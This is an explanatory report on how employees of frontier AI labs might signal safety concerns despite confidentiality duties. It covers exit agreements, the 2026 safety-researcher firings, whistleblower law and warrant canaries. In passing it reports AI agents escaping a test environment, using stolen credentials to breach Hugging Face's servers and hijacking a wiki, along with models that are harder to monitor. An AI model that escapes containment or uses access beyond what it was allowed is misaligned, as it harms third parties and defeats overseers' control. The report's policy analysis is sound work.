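# Channels for AI lab employees to signal safety concerns under confidentiality duties

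## What lab employees know and why they cannot say it

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. Their employees often learn of a danger before anyone outside does. Most employees also owe the lab a confidentiality duty, an obligation under a contract or trade secret law not to disclose what they learn at work. Several devices, some borrowed from surveillance law and securities regulation, might let an employee warn an overseer without breaking that duty. Overseers are the people who could act on a warning, including regulators, legislators, company boards, court-recognised monitors, outside evaluators and anyone else with a role in checking the lab. How well these devices could work depends on what employees know and what stops them from saying it.

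### What only insiders know

Labs test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and they decide how much of the results to publish. One recent example is chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a critical commentary by Koch with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), reports that OpenAI's own paper on its GPT-6 Astra model acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI published that conclusion but searched for the cause internally.

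Incidents are a second kind of inside knowledge. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. Koch et al. point out that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Nolan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German-language wiki, which the company reportedly knew about for months before independent researchers revealed it. By early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents.

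Staff also know which precautions a lab skipped or hurried. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a letter by members of Congress that cites The New York Times (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The executives reportedly answered that testing could not slow down without delaying the release. The lawmakers add that OpenAI's written reply to an earlier inquiry, dated 31 August, did not mention the warnings.

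Employees also know about models that nobody outside the lab has seen. OpenAI began training a system significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August 2026. Reporters learned of it from the company eleven days later, at a briefing on a mathematical result, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Asking labs for information does not always work. In September 2026, Congressman Greg Casar's office published letters in which he complained that OpenAI and Anthropic had been unwilling to give members of Congress the incident information they had requested.

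Lab employees can share opinions much more freely than facts. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote publicly that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still worked there, agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Neither man needed to disclose a test score or an incident report to say this. An overseer needs that kind of detail to act on such a warning, but the confidentiality duty fully covers it.

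### What holds them back

Almost every lab employee signs a confidentiality agreement on joining, and the obligation usually outlasts the job. The agreement covers unpublished facts such as evaluation results or the start date of a training run. Trade secret law protects much of the same information even if the employee has signed nothing. In the United States, this law covers information that has economic value because it is secret and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue a person who discloses it or ask a court to forbid the disclosure. Despite both restrictions, the law lets employees report some matters to the government.

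A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. An engineer who owes only confidentiality may say that a published safety report is weak, but one who has also signed a non-disparagement clause may not. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, scored them in its January 2026 index on whether they had stated that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers 0, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who want to raise concerns.

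Labs pay staff partly in equity, and a lab that can cancel shares an employee has already earned can discourage her from speaking out without suing her. Employment contracts may also send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case, so an employee who loses her job over a warning may never get to present the facts in public. AIWI calls forced arbitration a common tool for keeping corporate misconduct private. A bill before Congress would let AI whistleblowers go to federal court instead.

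Some of the pressure to keep quiet comes from outside any contract. The field is small, and a person's next employer will probably know their last one. People also keep quiet out of loyalty, or because they cannot tell which conversations are allowed.

### The 2024 exit agreements

OpenAI's old exit agreements combined several of these restraints. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked for two years on the company's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign one. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he gave up by refusing made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

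Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention it, which had kept the practice, apparently dating from 2017, out of public view. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the ban on criticism from its standard agreement and promised to release former staff from it, unless the company had agreed not to criticise them in return. More than 500 people may have signed, and outsiders soon tried to work out who was still silenced.

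Kokotajlo's refusal preserved his right to criticise, but he remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. He told readers that he was "still not completely free to speak".

On 4 June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signers objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, as the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported. They also objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A company that rushes a dangerous model through testing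 may break no law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection.

The letter asked labs to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism and not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. It contained few specifics. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one concrete allegation in the accompanying New York Times article, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the charges might look thin because the signers' agreements forbade them to say more. That may well be right, but readers could not tell whether a signer was barred from disclosing something alarming or had already said all they knew.

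### The October 2026 dismissals

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two outside safety organisations, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine its internal records for six days. METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. The investigators published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's.

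On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation and was negotiating commitments between companies to keep models monitorable. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust on which its work depended (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

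The company has kept to that account. On 9 October it announced that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

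The three replied in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they made public on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they dealt with outside parties beyond the mandates of their jobs. They also deny leaking a story about a less monitorable model design to the news site The Information. Their individual accounts differ a good deal:

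- Korbak was told in person, with nothing in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He got no details of what he had said or when. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for the investigation while he worked on it.
- Balesni was told that he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies it. By the letter's account he kept his managers informed, had the support of senior figures, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
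- Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She answers that the company had given her access for recruiting, that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported opening one sensitive message by accident within minutes.

By Wang's account, her case did not involve outside disclosure. In Balesni's case, both sides may agree that materials left the company. They would then be disputing whether the materials still contained anything sensitive and whether his permission covered it. Outsiders cannot settle this. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, with whom they shared it or which rules they broke, though Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. METR declined to comment. The documents that would settle the question are presumably also confidential.

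According to later reporting, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Many people who care about security use this setting, but it also deletes messages that could show whether the researchers did anything wrong. Constantin reports that on 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared and with whom, why it was a fireable offence, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked for a promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November for a reply.

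The three are probably not whistleblowers in the legal sense, although Casar called them that as soon as the news broke. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research organisation LawAI, said in a statement quoted by Nolan that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers from dismissal when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not when they go to the press or private third parties. He knew of no law that covers disclosure to an outside safety group. By his description, a group such as METR is a private third party even when the lab itself has invited it in. He thought such disclosure "probably shouldn't be" protected, but left open whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

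The effect on the remaining employees is the same whoever is right. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal in September is grounds for dismissal in October, everyone at OpenAI is "left guessing where the line is". Employees who are unsure will tend to avoid even conduct that might be allowed.

### The case for secrecy

Bullock did not explain his doubt, but there are good reasons for it. A description of a lab's infrastructure is useful to anyone who wants to steal a model or tamper with it. A full account of how an agent broke out of its test environment could help others repeat the attack before anyone fixes the weakness. Evaluations of dangerous abilities pose a similar risk, because the evidence that a model can do harm may include instructions for doing it. An employee who shares such information with a private group makes everyone else depend on how well that group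 protects its files.

Competition is usually the least sympathetic reason for confidentiality, since a lab can call almost anything commercially sensitive. But protecting commercial secrets sometimes also serves safety. The dismissed researchers complain that the story in The Information undermined their efforts to get companies to limit unmonitorable designs. They do not explain how, but news that a rival has gained from a risky technique could plausibly lead other labs to adopt it.

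Secrecy also encourages candour, because people write blunt memos and admit mistakes more readily when they expect only colleagues to read them. OpenAI defended the dismissals by saying that its work needs "a high degree of trust". The researchers also appeal to trust, but they want it to extend to outside experts.

These are reasons to limit who hears a secret and in how much detail, but they do not show that the lab alone should decide what an overseer learns. Koch, Turner and Scorah argue that under voluntary self-policing a company shares what it wants and hides the rest, and the late disclosures of 2026 support this. A channel that sent a warning to a suitable reader, with only the detail that reader needs, could satisfy most of the reasons for secrecy.

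### Four channels

Four kinds of channel try to let employees signal safety concerns despite confidentiality duties, ranging from almost no disclosure to nearly full disclosure. A warrant canary is a regularly repeated statement that some event has not happened. If the statement disappears, that suggests the event has happened. A periodic attestation is a statement, signed on a schedule, that a specified claim is true to the signer's knowledge. A refusal to sign, or a reservation, points the reader to a particular problem. With an escrowed disclosure, the employee leaves a report with a third party, who passes it on only if a set condition is met, such as the arrival of a second matching report. A designated recipient is a person or body to whom the law or a contract allows an employee to disclose confidential information, in full if necessary.

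The same questions apply to each channel: what message actually gets through, who reads it, whether courts would uphold the arrangement, and how an employer or employee could manipulate it.

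## Where the law overrides a confidentiality agreement

Confidentiality agreements are usually written more broadly than the law allows. American courts and agencies refuse to enforce some terms, and an employer breaks the law merely by including others. An employee can describe a danger outright when the agreement can't lawfully prevent it, but otherwise needs a channel that reveals less.

Four rules matter most to a lab employee in California: a general defence in contract law, an immunity in federal trade secret law, a section of the state's Labor Code, and a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares and other investments. All except the contract defence require at least a suspicion that somebody has broken the law.

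### The public-policy defence

Courts can refuse to enforce a contract when enforcement would do the public too much harm, and an employee can raise this as a defence if her employer sues her for breach. Under the usual American test, judges reject a term only if the public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. They look for that policy mainly in statutes and earlier decisions. They will readily reject a promise to hide a crime from the police, but will normally enforce one not to publish the company's source code.

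Much of what a lab employee might want to report falls between those two. How much she hands over also matters. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against Mary Cafasso, who had copied a huge volume of files from a General Dynamics subsidiary to support a fraud case on the government's behalf. The judges saw some merit in a public-policy exception for whistleblowers but did not decide whether to adopt one, because it would not have covered such indiscriminate copying.

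Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, see only "some chance" that a lab's attempt to enforce a broad confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower would fail, and an employee can use this defence only after she has spoken and the company has sued.

### Immunity under trade secret law

A lab can also sue over a disclosure as misuse of a trade secret. Congress limited this in 2016, when the Defend Trade Secrets Act added an immunity at 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). The text appears in WIPO's *United States Code, Title 18, Part I, Chapter 90*. An individual has no criminal or civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure that meets all of these conditions:

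- She makes it in confidence.
- She makes it to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney.
- She makes it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers court filings under seal, which the public cannot read.

The law gives an employee a broad choice of officials. The exception that Congress replaced in 2016 applied only if the agency had lawful authority over the violation. The current text has no such condition, so an employee does not lose the immunity by picking the wrong office. The immunity also covers disclosure to an attorney, which may matter even more in practice. An employee can show the evidence to her own lawyer, and ask whether it points to a violation, before she approaches the government. The word "indirectly" seems to allow disclosure through a go-between, who would presumably have to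 keep the material confidential too.

The immunity applies only to trade secret law, so a lab can still try a claim for breach of contract, and the employee would then have to rely on the public-policy defence. The immunity does not protect her job or excuse her if she broke into files she had no right to open. The word "solely" also leaves room for a dispute about motive. If she reports a violation partly because she hopes to delay a launch, the lab's lawyers could argue that the immunity does not cover her.

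Employers must mention the immunity, or refer to a policy on reporting violations, in any agreement on confidential information that they have signed or updated since May 2016. An employer that does neither can still sue the employee, but it cannot recover its lawyers' fees or exemplary damages (extra damages meant as punishment).

### California Labor Code section 1102.5

Bullock and Arnold called Section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Tofigh Law, an employer may not have a rule that stops an employee from taking information to law enforcement or other public authorities, to her superiors, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employer also may not retaliate against her for such a disclosure, or because it believes she might make one. She needs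 reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation.

The protection applies whether or not disclosing the information is part of the employee's job. A lab therefore cannot deny protection to a safety researcher who reported an unlawful test by arguing that reporting it was one of her duties.

The procedural rules also favour the employee. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when it decides whether to do so. An employer that loses may owe her a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, plus her lawyers' fees.

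Section 1102.5 at first protected only reports to the government, according to the California Supreme Court. In 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, legislators extended it to people who refuse to take part in illegal acts or who reported violations in an earlier job. It still does not cover disclosures to the press or to a private safety group, as Bullock pointed out after OpenAI's October dismissals. OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). Aschenbrenner later said he lost his job for sharing a safety document with outside researchers. If so, neither section 1102.5 nor the trade secret immunity would have protected him.

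Employees now have obvious officials to talk to. Nolan reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in the autumn of 2026 as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and that the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who gives information about a suspected violation to a public body conducting an investigation. The attorney general also runs a whistleblower hotline, which must keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review.

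The weakest part of the section is subdivision (g), which exempts employers' rules protecting "trade secret information" and actions they take against employees who break those rules. Read literally, it would let a lab fire an engineer for giving a state agency unpublished test results that are trade secrets, even though section 1833(b) would stop the lab from suing her under trade secret law for the same disclosure. A court might well reject that reading, because a technology company could call almost any evidence of its own wrongdoing a trade secret. Until a court settles the question, an employee would be safer describing the violation without technical detail.

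### SEC Rule 21F-17

Under Rule 21F-17, the SEC can penalise a company for the wording of an agreement, even if the company has never tried to enforce it. An employee mostly needs the other rules after her employer has acted against her.

eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* prohibits "any action to impede an individual" from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible securities law violation. This includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one, with an exception for information about a client's legal representation. Once an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff may talk to her without the consent of the company's lawyers.

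The SEC brought its first case over restrictive wording under the rule in April 2015. KBR, an engineering firm in Houston, had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement warning that it could discipline or fire them if they discussed the matter with outsiders without its legal department's approval. According to the SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015), KBR had apparently not stopped anyone from contacting the agency. KBR paid $130,000 and added language telling employees that they could report to federal agencies without its approval.

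J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in January 2024 for violating the SEC's whistleblower protection rule. For more than three years, it had asked retail clients to sign a confidential release if they received a credit or settlement of over $1,000. The release let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency first (SEC, *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule*, 2024). A lab that lets staff respond to official inquiries but not initiate contact would have the same problem.

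The SEC's whistleblower rule also applies to private companies. In September 2023, the SEC announced a $225,000 settlement with Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska (SEC, 2023). Its separation agreements let former staff take part in government investigations but required them to give up any whistleblower award, the money that the SEC pays to some informants. Only 22 people had signed, according to *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company*, an article by KKC, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

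According to Regulatory Oversight (2026), the SEC penalised the retailer Foot Locker over a similar waiver in May 2026, the agency's first such case under its new chair, Paul Atkins. About 148 departing employees had signed the waiver, and the company paid $148,000, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net.

These companies all settled, so no judge ruled on whether the SEC was reading its rule correctly. After the KBR case, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2015) called the reading surprisingly broad and pointed out that no court had accepted it. The SEC has since won at least one court ruling, against Collector's Coffee, which had put confidentiality terms into a share purchase agreement. Mondaq reports that a federal judge in New York held that the rule protects "any individual", not only employees.

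### The complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024, weeks after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, the press reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's contracts. A letter dated 1 July on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, to enforce the agency's rules swiftly and aggressively, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

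The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made employees waive their federal right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. According to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*, the agreements also allegedly made no exception for reports of securities violations. If the allegations are accurate, the consent requirement resembles KBR's and the waiver resembles Monolith's. On 1 August, Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators.

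The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. It may have found no violation, dropped the matter or kept a case open, but outsiders cannot tell because it generally does not comment on investigations. OpenAI had already changed its exit terms by the time the complaint became public, which might have reduced a penalty but would not necessarily have prevented one. Monolith, for example, paid a penalty even though it wrote to its former employees to correct its agreements.

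### A dangerous launch that breaks no law

Bullock and Arnold imagine a lab whose routine testing shows that a new model, with a bit of manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the lab adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misrepresents the test results in public and launches the model anyway. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain that the lab had broken any law, even with the misrepresentation. They doubted that an employee who reported this to a government agency in confidence, and lost her job for it, would have any legal recourse.

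Now suppose that the lab describes its tests vaguely but truthfully and breaks no promise, but an employee still believes that the launch will get people hurt. Neither the trade secret immunity nor section 1102.5 protects her, because she suspects no violation of law. She also has no possible securities violation to report to the SEC. She could still raise the public-policy defence, which does not strictly depend on illegality. But judges look for public policy in existing law, and no existing law forbids the launch, so she could lose her job and then lose a lawsuit.

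Her position is much better if the lab told investors that testing had found no serious risks. A false statement that matters to people buying shares can be securities fraud, whether or not the company is listed on an exchange. She can then contact the SEC, and the lab may not use her agreement to stop her. She can give officials the test results in confidence without liability under trade secret law. Section 1102.5 protects her job, subject to the argument over subdivision (g), and a court would have a strong reason to reject a contract claim. *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both filed to go public in June 2026. More employees may now be in her position, because a company that offers shares to the public has to describe its risks to them.

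The SEC, however, would investigate whether the lab deceived its investors, not whether the model is safe. The two questions sometimes overlap. In January 2025 the investment firm Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to settle charges that it had failed to address known vulnerabilities in its investment models and had broken Rule 21F-17, National Law Review reports. But Two Sigma managed its clients' money and owed them legal duties that a lab does not owe to everyone its model might harm. A fraud case would also be unlikely to stop a launch planned for next week.

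A broken public commitment is harder to classify. Suppose the lab promised outside testing before every launch and then skipped it. Breaking such a promise is not generally illegal in itself, but it may be if the promise deceived customers or investors, or if it was part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow. In any of these cases, the employee has a suspected violation to report, so she can use the trade secret immunity and section 1102.5. Rule 21F-17 helps only if the lab may have misled investors. If the lab worded its promise loosely, she has a much weaker basis for suspecting a violation.

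A state advisory group seemed to suggest protecting reports of lawful but risky conduct only where the conduct violated company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, responded that such a law would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

Some existing laws base protection on the danger being reported. US federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and railway workers may report hazardous conditions. Illinois protects workers in general who report substantial and specific dangers in good faith. British law, which matters to Google DeepMind's staff in London, covers reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be at risk, and it voids contract terms that would prevent a protected report.

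One argument for protecting only reports of illegal conduct is that it gives courts a standard to apply. Judging whether something is dangerous may require them to assess a forecast, and a loose rule could let a disgruntled employee give away secrets on a hunch. Bullock and Arnold support a federal AI whistleblower bill that would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers, but they accept that even this bill would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harms. Some of the gravest concerns among lab staff are about such harms.

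### Why an unenforceable clause still deters

No court will have ruled on an employee's agreement when she decides whether to speak. Bullock and Arnold note that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage her even if the lawsuit would fail. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, so she could win and still spend much of her savings on legal fees. California lets her recover fees if she wins a suit under section 1102.5, but that does not help much if the lab sues her first for breach of contract.

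Arbitration makes the law harder to predict. If an employee wins in a private hearing, the decision sets no precedent, and her colleagues may never hear of it. A confidential settlement has the same effect. The next employee must work out for herself whether the information is a trade secret, whether the conduct is a violation and whether the law lets her disclose it to the person she has chosen, and she may be wrong about any of these. A lawyer can advise her, but the advice will be full of caveats where courts have not ruled.

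Employers risk much less by writing overly broad agreements. A court that finds a clause contrary to public policy usually just declines to enforce it. The SEC can impose penalties, but those against KBR, Monolith and Foot Locker totaled about $500,000, less than a third of the lowest estimate of the equity Kokotajlo gave up at OpenAI.

The law also does little to protect a whistleblower's later career. Section 1102.5 forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for whistleblowing in an earlier job, but an applicant who never hears back from a lab will struggle to prove that whistleblowing was the reason.

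Any lab could easily copy KBR's remedy by stating in the agreement which agencies staff may contact without permission. An employee who suspects fraud would then know that she can call the SEC. But under these four rules, an employee who thinks a legal launch is unsafe would still have nobody outside the company she could safely tell.

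## Warrant canaries in surveillance law

Librarians and internet companies developed the warrant canary to alert people to government surveillance that the law forbade them to mention. The name comes from the caged canaries that coal miners took underground, which fell sick from carbon monoxide before the miners did. Lab employees are usually kept silent by private contracts rather than government orders, but most of what is known about warrant canaries comes from surveillance cases.

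### National security letters and their gag orders

A national security letter (NSL) is a written demand for a customer's records that the FBI can send without asking a judge first. Under the U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, a phone or internet company must hand over a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records if a senior FBI official certifies that they are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or spying. The FBI cannot use an NSL to read anyone's messages.

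Congress gave the FBI the power to issue national security letters (NSLs) in 1986. At first the FBI needed specific facts suggesting that the customer whose records it sought was a foreign power or its agent. The Patriot Act of 2001 removed that requirement, and the number of letters rose sharply. The FBI issued over 15,000 NSLs for information on US citizens and residents in 2012, according to Wexler's *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* (2014).

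An NSL often comes with a gag order, which forbids the recipient to reveal that it received the letter. The FBI can impose a gag if a senior official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life, or may interfere with an investigation or with diplomacy. The gag also binds the company's officers, employees and agents, so an engineer who retrieves the records may not mention the letter to her family. The company may tell its lawyer and anyone whose help it needs to comply, but the gag then binds them too.

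In 2004, Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider, brought the first court challenge to a national security letter. He could not publicly identify himself as the plaintiff until 2010.

Congress made gags easier to challenge in 2015. A recipient who objects now only has to notify the government, according to *In re National Security Letter* (2022), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The government then has 30 days to ask a court to uphold the gag, and the gag stays in force while the judge decides. The FBI must also reconsider each gag when the investigation closes and three years after it began. The NSL statute sets no penalty for breaking a gag, but a separate federal law makes it a crime to break one knowingly and with intent to obstruct an investigation.

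Few NSL recipients object to the gags. A government lawyer told the judges that the FBI issues tens of thousands of NSLs a year and faces very few lawsuits over gags, Courthouse News reported. He called the burden on recipients minimal because they need only mail a letter. Wexler suggests other reasons for the small number of lawsuits. A gagged company cannot look for others in the same position, may not be able to afford a lawyer, and may fear reprisals.

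The U.S. Code requires the government to publish the total number of national security letters every April. The total does not show which companies received them, so customers who want to know whether the FBI has approached their provider need some other sign.

### How a canary works

A company that wants to give its customers such a sign takes these steps:

1. Before any order arrives, it publishes a dated statement, such as "As of 1 March, we have received no national security letters."
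2. It publishes an updated version on a fixed schedule, perhaps every month or every quarter.
3. If an NSL with a gag arrives, the company announces nothing. When the next update is due, the statement would be false, so the company does not publish it.
4. Customers who check the page notice the gap and infer that an order has arrived.

The company has to start publishing the canary before it receives its first national security letter (NSL), while it has no secret to keep and nobody can accuse it of breaking a gag. It also needs to update the canary on a regular schedule, because otherwise customers could not tell whether it had stopped deliberately or just not got round to the next update.

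A canary's wording determines what customers can infer from it. If a company says only that it has received no NSLs, it can leave the statement up after receiving a court order under a different law. A broader statement covers more kinds of order, but customers can infer less from its removal about which kind the company received. A statement that the company has *never* received an order can work only once, because after it is removed, customers can't tell whether more orders have arrived.

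### From library signs to Reddit

In 2002, Steven Schear suggested warrant canaries on a mailing list for cypherpunks, activists who promote privacy through cryptography, as a way to learn when the government was targeting internet providers' customers. Librarians at the time worried that the Patriot Act would force them to hand over borrowing records in secret. That same year, Jessamyn West, a Vermont librarian, published five signs that she thought libraries could legally display. One said that the FBI had not been there and advised readers to watch closely for the sign's removal. In 2006, Congress exempted most libraries from national security letters (NSLs).

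A paper sign is easy to forge and can fall down by accident. rsync.net, a cloud storage company that in 2006 became the first business to publish a canary, tried to make its statement harder to fake. It added a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It also quoted a recent news headline to prove that it had not written the statement months earlier and scheduled it to post automatically. Copies on servers in other countries made it harder for one government to alter every version.

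These safeguards show who signed a statement and roughly when, but a company under pressure can sign a false statement with a real key and a current headline. SpiderOak, another storage company, tried to address this in August 2014. It planned to post an "All Clear!" message every six months, signed by three people in different places. An agency that wanted to keep a false canary going would need all three to cooperate. But the canary could also lapse because one signer had lost a key or fallen ill.

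Other designs relied more on software. In 2013, the writer Cory Doctorow proposed a service that would send each company a random number at set intervals. The company would sign and return the number to indicate that it had received no secret orders. Wexler expected providers to build similar alerts into their systems. A provider could install a tripwire that notified users whenever anyone opened their data, and an outside firm could test it by regularly requesting data. If the provider removed the tripwire to obey a secret order, the test would fail. She acknowledges that such a system is only as trustworthy as the provider running it.

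After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, much larger companies took up canaries. Apple stated on 5 November 2013 that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to obtain business records. Tumblr followed in February 2014. Reddit reported in January 2015 that it had never received an NSL or any other classified request for user information, but it omitted the statement from its next annual report, published on 31 March 2016. When users asked why, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said he had been advised not to comment either way.

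### Can the government compel a lie?

The legal argument for canaries rests on the difference between forbidding speech and compelling it. A gag order forbids a company from disclosing a national security letter (NSL). But if the company stops publishing its canary after receiving one, the government can keep the letter secret only by forcing the company to publish a statement that is now false.

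The Supreme Court has long limited compelled speech under the First Amendment. It held in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943) that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag, and in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering up the motto "Live Free or Die" on his licence plates. Both cases were about beliefs, but in 1988 the Court applied the same principle to statements of fact that a state required from professional fundraisers. None of these cases involved a national security secret.

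Outside commercial matters, courts apply strict scrutiny when the government makes someone express a message for the sake of the message. The government must then prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. This holds even when the message is true, so Wexler argues that a forced lie should face at least the same test. The government might fail it, because it already lets some companies report the number of orders they receive within a broad range and could let a company with a canary do the same instead of making it lie. But switching from "none" to a range would reveal that something had changed, an objection Wexler expects the government to raise.

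She also answers the government's defense that gags suppress only what a recipient learned from the government. A company with a canary was already speaking about NSLs before the FBI contacted it, and the gag interrupts that speech.

In 2013, the government ordered the email service Lavabit to hand over customer information and keep quiet about it. In its appeal, Lavabit complained that the government had insisted that its customers be "affirmatively misled" into thinking the service was still secure. Its founder, Ladar Levison, shut the service down and posted a message saying that Congress had passed laws preventing him from speaking freely. Journalists soon guessed that he had received a secret order, though they could not tell what kind. A court held Levison in contempt for delaying compliance with the orders, so the case did not settle whether closing a service counts as disclosure.

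Many people who understand the technology doubt that the argument would work. Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the encrypted messaging app Signal, wrote in September 2014 that every lawyer he had consulted thought removing a canary would probably have the same legal consequences as announcing the order. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in 2015 that he had never believed in canaries. They depend on the idea that a ban on speaking cannot stop someone from *not* speaking, and he did not think this would persuade judges. He could also imagine a secret order that specifically forbade the recipient to trigger its canary.

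The wording of the NSL statute supports the view that letting a canary lapse can violate a gag order. It forbids a recipient to "disclose to any person" that the FBI has sought information, and people can disclose things without words. If a company has told its customers in advance what its silence will mean, a judge could reasonably treat the silence as a disclosure. The company would also struggle to claim an innocent purpose, since it set up the canary to reveal what the gag order keeps secret.

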